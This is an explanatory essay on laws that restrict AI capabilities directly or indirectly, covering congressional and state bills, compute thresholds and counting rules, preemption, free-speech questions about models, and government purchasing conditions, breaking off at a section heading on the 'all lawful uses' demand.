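# Indirect government restrictions on AI capabilities and the laws written to prevent them

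## Direct and indirect restrictions on AI capabilities

Governments can limit how powerful AI systems become, and who may release or use them, by making rules about AI, and they can reach much the same result through rules about something else. Suppose a state legislature forbids anyone to release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A developer with such a model knows what the law forbids and can challenge it in court. Now suppose the state has no such law but takes four other steps. An official warns the company whose data centres run the model that its dealings with the state may suffer. The purchasing office writes into public contracts that the contractor may not use a model of that kind anywhere in its business. A registry must accept a safety filing before the developer can release the model, and it never does. The state taxes models at or above that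 level of capability, at a rate no seller could pay. Any one of these steps could keep the model off the market, even though no law forbids its release.

A capability restriction is a government measure that limits what an AI system may be able to do, or how powerful a system anyone may build, release or use. A direct restriction explicitly targets the AI system or its capability through a ban, a cap or a permit requirement. An indirect restriction formally targets something else, such as a supplier, a contract, a filing or a tax, but still has the effect of a capability restriction.

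Bills in Congress provide examples of both. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a user could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. It was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, and Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design and build better AI.

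The bill also shows how hard it is to write a direct restriction. It would cover any system with a "precursor" trait, and the first trait on its list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but close reading, points out that the sponsors credit today's models with that capacity in their own press release. On that reading, the bill would ban products already on sale. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is a narrower direct restriction. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than a set amount of computation to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

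The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 formally targets buildings, but the findings in the bill's *Section by Section* (2026) summary begin with warnings of catastrophe from unchecked AI development. The sponsors have thus put in writing the link between the bill's formal target and its real one, which is usually left unstated.

Whether a law counts as an indirect restriction depends on its effect, which is a matter of degree. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 28 data-centre laws enacted by US states in the first half of 2026. Oklahoma required electricity companies to charge their largest customers the full cost of serving them. Idaho limited the sources from which data centres may buy cooling water. Washington and Maine reduced tax breaks, and dozens of cities paused construction. Each of these measures makes computing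 power more expensive or slower to build, and so indirectly limits the models that developers can train. Hardly anyone would call the Oklahoma law a cap on AI, since it protects other customers' electricity bills and applies regardless of what the servers compute. A city's ban on new data centres comes closer, though the developer can build in the next county. Anyone drafting a prohibition on indirect restrictions has to decide how much effect is enough, and how to treat a generally applicable law, i.e. one that treats AI in the same way as other products or activities, when AI companies bear most of its cost.

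Much AI law doesn't restrict capabilities. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or crime. It allows a model of any power as long as the developer has no prohibited purpose. The developer's intent is decisive, as the National Law Review explains, and the act protects developers when someone else misuses their systems.

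### Laws that restrict and laws that protect

The Sanders–Casar and Hawley–Blumenthal bills would restrict AI capabilities. Protective statutes instead limit the government's power to restrict AI. Some states have passed right-to-compute acts, which bind their own agencies, cities and counties. A federal bar on state AI laws binds the states. Neither kind of law limits the federal government, unless Congress also includes a limit on federal agencies in the federal law.

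A single bill can both limit state regulation of AI and impose federal rules on developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft that would have stopped states for three years from legislating on how AI systems are built, while leaving them free to regulate use. The same draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, another bill by the same two members, may strike a different balance. Trahan has been reworking it to displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,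 2026). That version would give developers little protection from strict state laws.

Measures that protect AI from direct restrictions can leave room for indirect ones. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but it listed categories that the federal government should leave alone, including state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state that feared a lawsuit over a cap on models could therefore still limit the data centres where companies train them. Brennen thinks the exemption may have steered legislators towards data centres, but that legislators would probably have turned to them anyway. The number of data-centre laws supports this caution, since states had passed 27 by the same date in 2025, one fewer than in 2026. In 2026, however, both Democratic and Republican legislatures enacted limits for the first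 time. This is weak evidence that any state restricted data centres as a substitute for restricting AI itself.

Both developers and governments may try to circumvent laws on AI capabilities. A developer may try to get around a restriction, for instance by splitting one large training run among several companies so that none of them crosses the legal threshold. Sanders and Casar had developers in mind when they proposed penalties for anyone who attempts to "circumvent" their ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A government may try to get around a protective statute, for instance by pressing a cloud company to drop a model that the state has no power to ban. Anti-circumvention clauses are meant to stop indirect means from defeating a statute's rule. A clause aimed at developers prohibits more private conduct, while one aimed at governments has to cover more kinds of official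 act, including those that leave no formal order, and the usual remedy is a court order rather than a prison term. The main concern here is circumvention by governments.

### What a frontier developer depends on

Indirect restrictions work because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, depend on a few other parties. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to describe its dependencies to investors when it prepared to list its shares in autumn 2026.

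Anthropic describes its reliance on advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, above all by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, as a significant vulnerability in its filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Chips also attract governments because computing power is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to see. Ansari (2026), summarising the literature in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes computing power as detectable because large training runs draw a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can license and block the sale of advanced chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count the operations. The count is only a stand-in for capability, and Ansari notes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

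Most developers then rent the data centres in which the chips run. By early 2026 Anthropic had long-term computing commitments of more than $417 billion, covering 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google, which supply computing to Anthropic, also sell its products. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through their cloud marketplaces, and they kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies are large investors in Anthropic, and both sell competing models. An official who persuaded one of them to stop dealing with Anthropic would interrupt both its computing supply and its sales, and possibly future investment. Cloud companies are also a natural place to apply pressure because they already log, for billing, which chips a customer uses and for how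 long. Ansari rates monitoring based on such records as deployable today.

AI developers depend on large customers, including the government. When a government stops buying from a developer, it may also press its contractors to stop, which would cost the developer much more revenue than the public contracts alone.

A developer may also need permission to release a model, even when it did not expect to. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. American customers therefore lost access too, although the restrictions formally targeted exports. The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the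 models.

Finance is the last link in the chain and connects the others. Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay by use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. At the end of 2025 its non-cancellable commitments were $54.6 billion, about twelve times that year's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. A developer in that position can survive a bad quarter, but a measure that slows sales for long enough could leave it unable to pay its suppliers. How soon that could happen depends on how much cash it has. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, its cash at $131 billion, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. On those figures, a short interruption would hurt the company but not endanger it.

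Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list every exposure and say little about how likely each one is. Exposure also varies by developer. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so there is no separate cloud host for a government to warn, but it still needs electricity, a market and a factory to make the chips.

### Preemption, strict scrutiny and the government's different roles

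Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by describing the ones it sets aside. Courts can also infer preemption where a state rule conflicts with a federal one, or where federal rules occupy a whole field. A presidential order with no statute behind it does not displace state law, so Trump's December 2025 order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money.

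Preemption often removes part of a state law and leaves the rest. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said that a federal statute along the lines of the White House's March 2026 legislative plan "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code while leaving some parts standing". The Texas act requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI to patients and forbids the development of certain systems. A federal bar on state laws about development, but not use, would presumably leave the disclosure duty alone and put the development ban in doubt, though the result would depend on where Congress drew the line between the two.

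Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test that American courts apply to a law that burdens a constitutional right. The government has to prove that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more than that interest requires. A state that wants to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons surely has a compelling interest, but a ban on every model above a certain size could still fail if most of those models give no such help and a safeguard on the dangerous answers would be enough. Ordinary economic regulation needs only some rational connection to a legitimate aim, which is far easier to show, so the choice of test often decides the case. Legislators can also write the strict test into a statute, as Montana's did in 2025 for restrictions on the private use of computing resources.

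These limits apply most plainly when a government regulates, meaning that it commands private parties and punishes those who disobey. A government has much more freedom as a buyer, because nobody has a general right to its business. Under the market participant exception, a state that acts as an ordinary buyer or seller is not regulating, so preemption does not apply. That freedom has limits. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a federal judge ruled that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, while making clear that the government need not use the company's products. Taxes also differ from regulation, because anyone who pays a tax may continue the taxed activity. Courts have long accepted taxes that discourage the activity they apply to, although they may treat a charge differently if it is heavy enough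 to work as a punishment. A government that cannot regulate a model therefore has reason to describe its actions as buying or taxing, especially when the protective statute mentions only "regulation".

### Whether a model is protected speech

Courts have not settled whether building or running a model is protected speech. If it clearly were, many capability restrictions would have to pass a demanding constitutional test, regardless of statute. The arguments on this question also concern different things that are easy to confuse.

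First Amendment protection is easiest to argue for what a model writes. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the right to receive information, which belongs to the reader and does not depend on who or what produced the text. He adds that a developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails are editorial choices, like those of the social media platforms in the Supreme Court's 2024 decision *Moody v. NetChoice*. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, makes a related argument based on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company's employees write a document of values, which they call a constitution, and train the model on it, so shaping the model could itself count as expression.

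Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are harder to defend as speech. A commentator in Lawfare accepts that source code can be speech because programmers use it to convey ideas, but argues that weights are different because they serve only as instructions to a machine. This objection matters for capability restrictions because many of them would govern training or possession rather than any particular answer. A cap on capability also does not single out what a model says, which helps the government because courts reserve strict scrutiny mainly for laws that target speech by its content and apply a milder test to laws that burden speech only incidentally.

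The few rulings so far are narrow. In May 2025, in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech (quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*). In February 2026, the federal appeals court for New Jersey accepted that computer code can be protected speech but ruled against a maker of files for 3D-printed guns because the company had not shown that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A developer relying on that decision would have to prove what its model or code expresses, and to whom.

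Two suits by Elon Musk's company xAI might have produced clearer answers. In April 2026 it challenged Colorado's general AI act, partly on free-speech grounds. Within weeks the parties agreed to suspend enforcement, and the legislature replaced the act in May, before any court had decided the speech question. The other suit challenges a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to block that law, and an appeals panel seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The panel had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even a clear ruling would leave much undecided, because a duty to publish facts about a product raises different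 questions from a ban on making it.

Because the constitutional right is in doubt, a developer's most dependable protection is often a statute, so its wording matters more. In a constitutional case, a court can look past the form of a measure to its purpose. The judge in the Anthropic case found that officials meant to make an example of the company, based on what they had said and done at the time. Officials may leave less evidence of their purpose when they quietly warn a developer's cloud host or impose a tax with a plausible revenue purpose, and the developer may then have to argue from the statute alone. The outcome may depend on whether a word such as "restrict" or "regulate" covers what the government did.

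## Why a capability restriction invites workarounds

A protective statute usually blocks some ways of restricting capability and leaves others open, so a government that still wants the restriction can use one of those instead. It has other options because a developer needs several things at once, and losing any one of them can stop a model. The switch is also easy to disguise, because no statute has a reliable unit for capability. A government can write its rule about computing power, revenue or electricity and deny that the rule has anything to do with capability.

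### Substitution between routes

A government can stop a model by cutting off just one of the things its developer depends on, such as chips, data centres, customers or money. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that rules for frontier models generally target bottlenecks such as computing power and the few large companies that can afford it, which keeps the rules narrow. An official with no power to regulate AI can target the same bottlenecks.

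The argument applies only to inputs that the developer cannot replace. Pressure works best where suppliers are few, because a developer that loses one cloud company may be able to rent from another that has spare capacity and has not received the same warning.

Indirect routes are also quicker than legislation, since an official can telephone a cloud company the same day they decide to act. Members of the New York Assembly introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction, and most of its remaining provisions concern disclosure.

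A government's call to warn a cloud company about a developer is also harder to detect than a bill, which has a public text. The call may leave no record, and the company can present the loss of service as a business decision. A developer that finds out must prove that the government caused the decision before it can argue that the government acted unlawfully. The cloud company could give the best evidence, but it may value good relations with the state more than it values one customer.

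Indirect routes have drawbacks for a government as well. The intermediary has its own interests. Amazon and Google, for example, have reason to resist because they own part of Anthropic and earn money from its sales. The measure may also be much too broad, because a developer that loses its data centres loses the use of its harmless models as well as the dangerous one.

Closing one indirect route may do little while others stay open. Suppose a statute forbids direct caps on models but leaves a government four indirect routes: its contracts, a cloud company, a registry and a tax. If each route independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%. Closing one route lowers that chance to 66%, closing two lowers it to 51%, and closing three lowers it to 30%. The first closure therefore lowers the chance by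 only 10 percentage points, while closing the last remaining route lowers it by 30.

The four routes are not independent, because they share causes. A determined governor, or a state court that defers to officials, makes all four more likely to work. Suppose that half of all governments are determined and succeed on each route with probability 0.5, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one of the four routes works is now 64%, and closing two of them lowers it only to 47%. If the routes always worked or failed together, the chance would stay at 30% until the legislature closed the last one.

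The assumption also leaves out displacement, since officials who lose two routes may put more effort into the other two. If that raises the probability of success on each from 0.3 to 0.5, the overall chance of success is 75%, almost the same as before the routes were closed. With either correction, closing half of the routes reduces the chance of success by less than the simple calculation suggests.

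### Measuring capability by computing power

A legislature that wants to restrict capability directly has to specify which models it means, but there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. A model may write excellent software but be poor at chemistry, and its test score depends on the questions and on how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Statutes therefore use the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, or test results as stand-ins for capability.

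A compute threshold counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the American laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Both rest on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more computing power and data perform better by a roughly predictable amount. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the 10^26 threshold in 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, but California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold in state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' acts as following one template.

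The compute threshold has a different legal effect in the EU than in the three American states. In the EU, training with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A model below the threshold can still qualify if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has such capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it does. In the three American states, whether a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" depends on whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, not on how capable it turns out to be.

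None of the three state acts caps capability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that California chose transparency and disclosure over capability restrictions. Developers above the computing-power threshold must publish reports on their models and notify the state of serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that describes the capability thresholds they use. The state laws thus use computing power as their measure and leave companies to assess dangerous capability. A legislature could later tie a capability cap to the same measure, but the cap would have that measure's weaknesses.

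Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, judge thresholds by how closely they track risk, how well they resist circumvention, how clear they are and how easily they adapt. Training compute does well on clarity because a developer usually knows in advance whether a run will come near the threshold. It does worse on adaptability because the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes.

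Three developments have weakened the link between the count of training operations and what a model can do. First, developers now spend much more computing power on training after the first large run, and the gain per operation is different there. Second, they can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. Third, a model can produce better answers if it uses more computing power when answering, by working through a problem at length or trying it many times. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that outside developers can extend a finished model with tools, and governments can combine it with classified data, in ways its maker could not test before release.

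Arnold and Bernardo accept much of this but point out that, when models use the same amount of compute at the time of use, the one with more training still tends to do better. This supports using training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. It gives less support to a fixed threshold with heavy consequences, because a model just below the threshold may now be as capable as one well above it. Heavy consequences also give developers a reason to stay just below the threshold, much as firms cluster below a tax threshold.

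If developers avoid a legislature's threshold by staying below it, the legislature may turn to measures that need no definition of capability. For example, a purchasing office can name a supplier it will not use. The difficulty of defining capability also weakens statutes meant to prevent government restrictions. If a statute forbids limits on "capability", a state can tax training runs above a certain size, or ration their electricity, and argue that it has limited only computing. That argument becomes more plausible as the link between compute and capability weakens.

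### Counting rules against avoidance by developers

Legislators can fix some of the threshold's weaknesses by specifying what counts toward it. The table lists the main rules, the kind of avoidance each one addresses, and where each is in force or enacted.

| Counting rule | Avoidance it answers | Laws that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute: later training counts | Stopping the first run below the line and continuing afterwards | EU, California, New York, Illinois |
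| Affiliates' revenue counts together | Training through a small subsidiary | California, New York, Illinois |
| People acting in concert count as one person | Dividing a project among nominally separate firms | New York, Illinois |
| Distilled models count | Reproducing a covered model with little training | None of the three states; New York repealed its rule |
| An agency may change the threshold | Relying on a number that has gone out of date | EU |

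The American rule on cumulative compute appears in the same words in all three states. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning means further training on selected data, and reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. A hypothetical developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does so alone.

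Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting it only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that fine-tuning begins to improve general performance measurably, by about 2%, at roughly that point. The states count all of it. Their rule is easier to apply and removes the incentive to keep fine-tuning just below 15%, but a minor late adjustment can push a model over the threshold.

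It is harder to tell whether these laws cover a company that modifies somebody else's model. Cooley advises such companies to check whether the modification brings them within the New York act. The wording suggests that small changes will not. California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a firm that lightly adapts a very large model has presumably not used enough itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a shorter definition, which covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so it is less clear whether the act covers such a firm.

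The affiliate rule combines companies' revenue but not their computing power. A developer is "large" if it and all the companies under common control with it had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A rich parent company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by having a subsidiary with no sales do the training. But a new company that has raised billions from investors and had no revenue the previous year is not large, no matter what it trains. California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

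Splitting the training itself is a different problem, because the firms involved may have no common owner. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and Illinois uses the same phrase. A prosecutor could argue that three firms that divided one training run were a single developer. California's act does not define "person", so the argument would be harder there. It is unclear how much coordination the phrase requires, and the New York act has not yet taken effect.

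New York's original act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A buyer who acquired all rights in a model also took over the seller's duties. Amendments in March 2026 removed both rules, along with a requirement that computing for the original model cost more than $100 million. California had considered other solutions in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The final bill covered copies of a large model, whether modified or not. An earlier draft would have covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

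A benchmark rule of that kind comes closest to measuring capability, but the developer may not know whether it applies until the model is finished. Under a distillation rule, the company that makes the smaller model may not know how much computing power went into the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest that regulators assume reusing an older model cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten, and raise the compute count accordingly. Arnold and Bernardo would decide whether to cover copies of a model according to the duty the rule imposes. Two similar models hardly need separate paperwork, but a rule meant to prevent a dangerous use fails if it omits the copies.

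No rule in the table counts the computing done when a model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it, but much of it happens after release, on customers' instructions, and a developer deciding whether the law applies cannot know how much there will be. Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to cover models that gain their ability from computing at the time of use. Goemans and colleagues would instead keep the rules about models and add rules about other parties, including the cloud companies that run the models. This is a genuine technical reason to regulate cloud companies, but a government with a different motive could also cite it.

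Every threshold eventually needs revision, and Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. A threshold can come to cover too many models as ordinary ones grow past it, or too few as developers achieve more with less compute. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted in the original law. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, Bertuzzi wrote, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026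 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had placed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

The American states left changes to the threshold to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The New York and Illinois agencies may include recommendations in their annual reports. New York's agency may also make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting duties, but the provision granting these powers does not mention changing the threshold.

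This caution means that a legislature may take a year or more to correct a threshold that has gone wrong. The reason for it is that an agency with the power to lower a threshold can bring many more developers under a law without a vote, which is itself a way to restrict AI indirectly. Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting the agency with a purpose clause, such as one that confines updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. Regular review dates and a duty to hear outside comment would make unexpected changes less likely.

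### Telling evasion from the ordinary use of a power

Defenders of indirect measures can object that governments hold general powers over contracts, taxes and exports for reasons that have little to do with AI. When a state buys software, choosing one supplier means rejecting others. It also has to raise money, and AI companies may be able to pay substantial taxes. The Biden administration's controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022, limited what Chinese developers could train, but they did so openly and under a power meant for keeping sensitive technology from adversaries. Legislatures grant such powers in broad terms because they expect officials to apply them to products that don't exist yet. If every decision that hindered an AI developer counted as evasion, AI companies would have an immunity that other suppliers lack.

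The objection is right about most uses of these powers. If it were right about all of them, a protective statute would bind only governments that openly name their target. Four criteria help courts and drafters distinguish workarounds from ordinary uses: the purpose of the measure, its effect, whether it singles out particular developers, and whether the legislature had already rejected a direct restriction.

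A state's purpose comes closest to what people mean by evasion. A state does what the statute forbids if it drops a supplier to force its model off the market, but not if it drops the supplier because the model failed an accuracy test. Purpose is hard to prove, however, because an official more careful than those in the Anthropic case would write a memo giving cost as the reason. Motives are also often mixed, since a treasurer may both need the revenue and dislike powerful models.

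A measure's effect is easier to observe than its intent. If developers remain free to train and release what they like, the measure is not a capability restriction, even if its author hoped it would be. But a test based on effect alone would cover too many ordinary laws, such as Oklahoma's rule on electricity costs. It helps to compare the effect with the stated aim. For example, a state that wants to keep its confidential files away from a certain model can forbid contractors to use the model on those files. Also forbidding them to use it for any other client does nothing to protect the files.

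Singling out matters because a government with an ordinary aim usually applies its rule to everyone who poses the same problem. If a fee applies to one developer but spares a competitor that costs the state about as much, the state should have to explain the difference. The criterion works less well for frontier AI than for most industries, because so few companies train models this large that even a neutral rule may apply to only five or six. It can also mislead, since a government that finds a real security flaw in one supplier's product is entitled to exclude only that supplier, and a prohibitive tax on all large models is still a restriction even though it singles out no one.

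A legislature's earlier refusal to impose a restriction can be strong evidence that an indirect version is a workaround. The original RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the 2026 amendments removed that prohibition. If a New York agency now refused to contract with any company that had released such a model to anyone, it would be restoring that restriction through the state's purchases.

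Refusals are often ambiguous, though. New York's lawmakers changed the act partly to satisfy the governor and to match California, so the change doesn't show that they thought dangerous models should be free to enter the market. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it, questioning in his message whether cost and computing power were the right basis for regulation. He objected to the threshold, which left open what he thought of restricting capability by some better measure. Most bills die without a vote, for lack of time or attention. A refusal should therefore count most when the same body recently rejected the same restriction on its merits.

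The criteria carry different weight. A substantial effect on capability is necessary, because without it there is nothing to evade. Singling out and an earlier refusal are mainly evidence of purpose, which officials seldom admit. Where motives are mixed, a court can ask whether the government would have taken the same step, in the same form, if the model had been less capable and the supplier otherwise identical. A state that would have cancelled the contract anyway, because the price was too high or the product kept failing, has used its power in the ordinary way. If the only change between renewing the contract and cancelling it was the model's score on a test of hacking ability, the state has more to explain. It may still have a good answer, such as that it could not safely run the model on its own network, but that would justify only keeping the model off the network, not demanding that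 the developer withdraw it from everyone else.

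## Conditions attached to government purchases

A government can set terms for the software it buys, and a supplier can either accept them or decline the contract. Officials often need no new law to do this. Purchasing is therefore a convenient way to influence what AI models do. It is also hard for a protective statute to prevent, since every government has to be able to choose what it buys.

### How a contract term can change a product sold to everyone

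Suppose a state's purchasing office wants to discourage models that score above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. It starts with a contract term that forbids contractors to use such a model and obliges them to put the same term in every subcontract, an arrangement known as flow-down. The office then asks each company to certify in writing that it complies. In the federal system, a company that knowingly signs a false certificate to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, so a cautious company may remove the model even from systems the term probably doesn't cover. Finally, the office can exclude the developer by name, which stops contractors from using any of the developer's products on state work.

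A purchase condition affects other customers only if the developer changes its product to keep the state's business, which depends largely on how much revenue the condition puts at risk. A developer with annual sales of $100 million might receive $3 million from the state, $5 million from contractors for use in state work, and $20 million from the same contractors for use in the rest of their business. A condition that covers only state work puts $8 million at risk, and one that covers everything the contractors do puts $28 million at risk. If a weaker model would lose the developer $15 million in sales to other customers, the developer would refuse the narrow condition and comply with the broad one. A developer that can afford to make a separate version for the government may avoid this choice.

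The narrow and broad terms also differ legally. A state that declines to buy a model, or bars it from state work, is deciding what to pay for. If it refuses to deal with anyone who uses the model anywhere, it is using its purchases to govern conduct outside the contract. Some cases fall in between. If a contractor's staff handle state and other clients' files on the same network, the state has a reason to care what other software runs on it.

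### When a state acts as an ordinary buyer

Four Supreme Court cases on labour law and foreign policy, all involving states, show how courts distinguish buying from regulating. They matter for AI because, where a federal law preempts state regulation, the market participant exception may let a state keep, as a purchasing condition, a requirement it could not enact as a rule.

A Wisconsin law barred the state from buying from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The ban lasted three years, and the state applied it to Gould, a manufacturer that no longer owned the divisions that had committed the violations. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal labour law preempted the ban, because Wisconsin was punishing conduct unrelated to how well a company performed its state contracts. If federal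 law left the release of AI models to federal regulators, a state that refused all business with any developer that had released a model above a certain size would be in much the same position.

By contrast, the Court unanimously allowed the condition in the Boston Harbor case, *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993). The public authority in charge of cleaning up the harbour required every contractor on the project to accept a labour agreement with the unions, which included a promise not to strike for ten years. The Court reasoned that a private owner of a large building project might want the same promise, and that the authority had tailored the condition to one job. Under this test, a state can justify a contract term about AI by its interest in getting particular work done. For example, it could require a hospital contractor to use only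 models that had passed an accuracy test on medical records.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress had imposed its own, milder sanctions and given the President power to adjust them. Without deciding whether the market participant exception applied, the Court held that the state law obstructed the federal scheme because it penalised business that Congress had chosen to allow and the President could not lift it in a negotiation. If Congress set up a graduated federal scheme for frontier models, a state boycott of models that passed federal review would be open to the same objection.

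In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that federal labour law preempted provisions of a California law that barred certain recipients of state funds from using those funds to help or hinder union organising. California argued that it was only controlling its own money, and recipients remained free to spend theirs. The Court found that the legislature had acted to promote a general labour policy, and that the record-keeping and the risk of lawsuits would discourage employers from speaking even at their own expense. An AI term could have a similar effect. If a contractor had to prove which of its employees' queries to a model served the state contract, the cheapest way to comply would be to stop using the model.

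These cases don't limit the federal government, which doesn't need an exception from preemption. It is limited by the Constitution and by the statutes that give agencies their purchasing powers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government could decide what its grants to fight HIV/AIDS paid for, but couldn't require recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. This distinction between the funded programme and the recipient's other conduct is similar to the one in *Gould*, but it protects speech rather than federal authority. The main test of these limits in AI is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

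### The two limits and the "all lawful uses" demand

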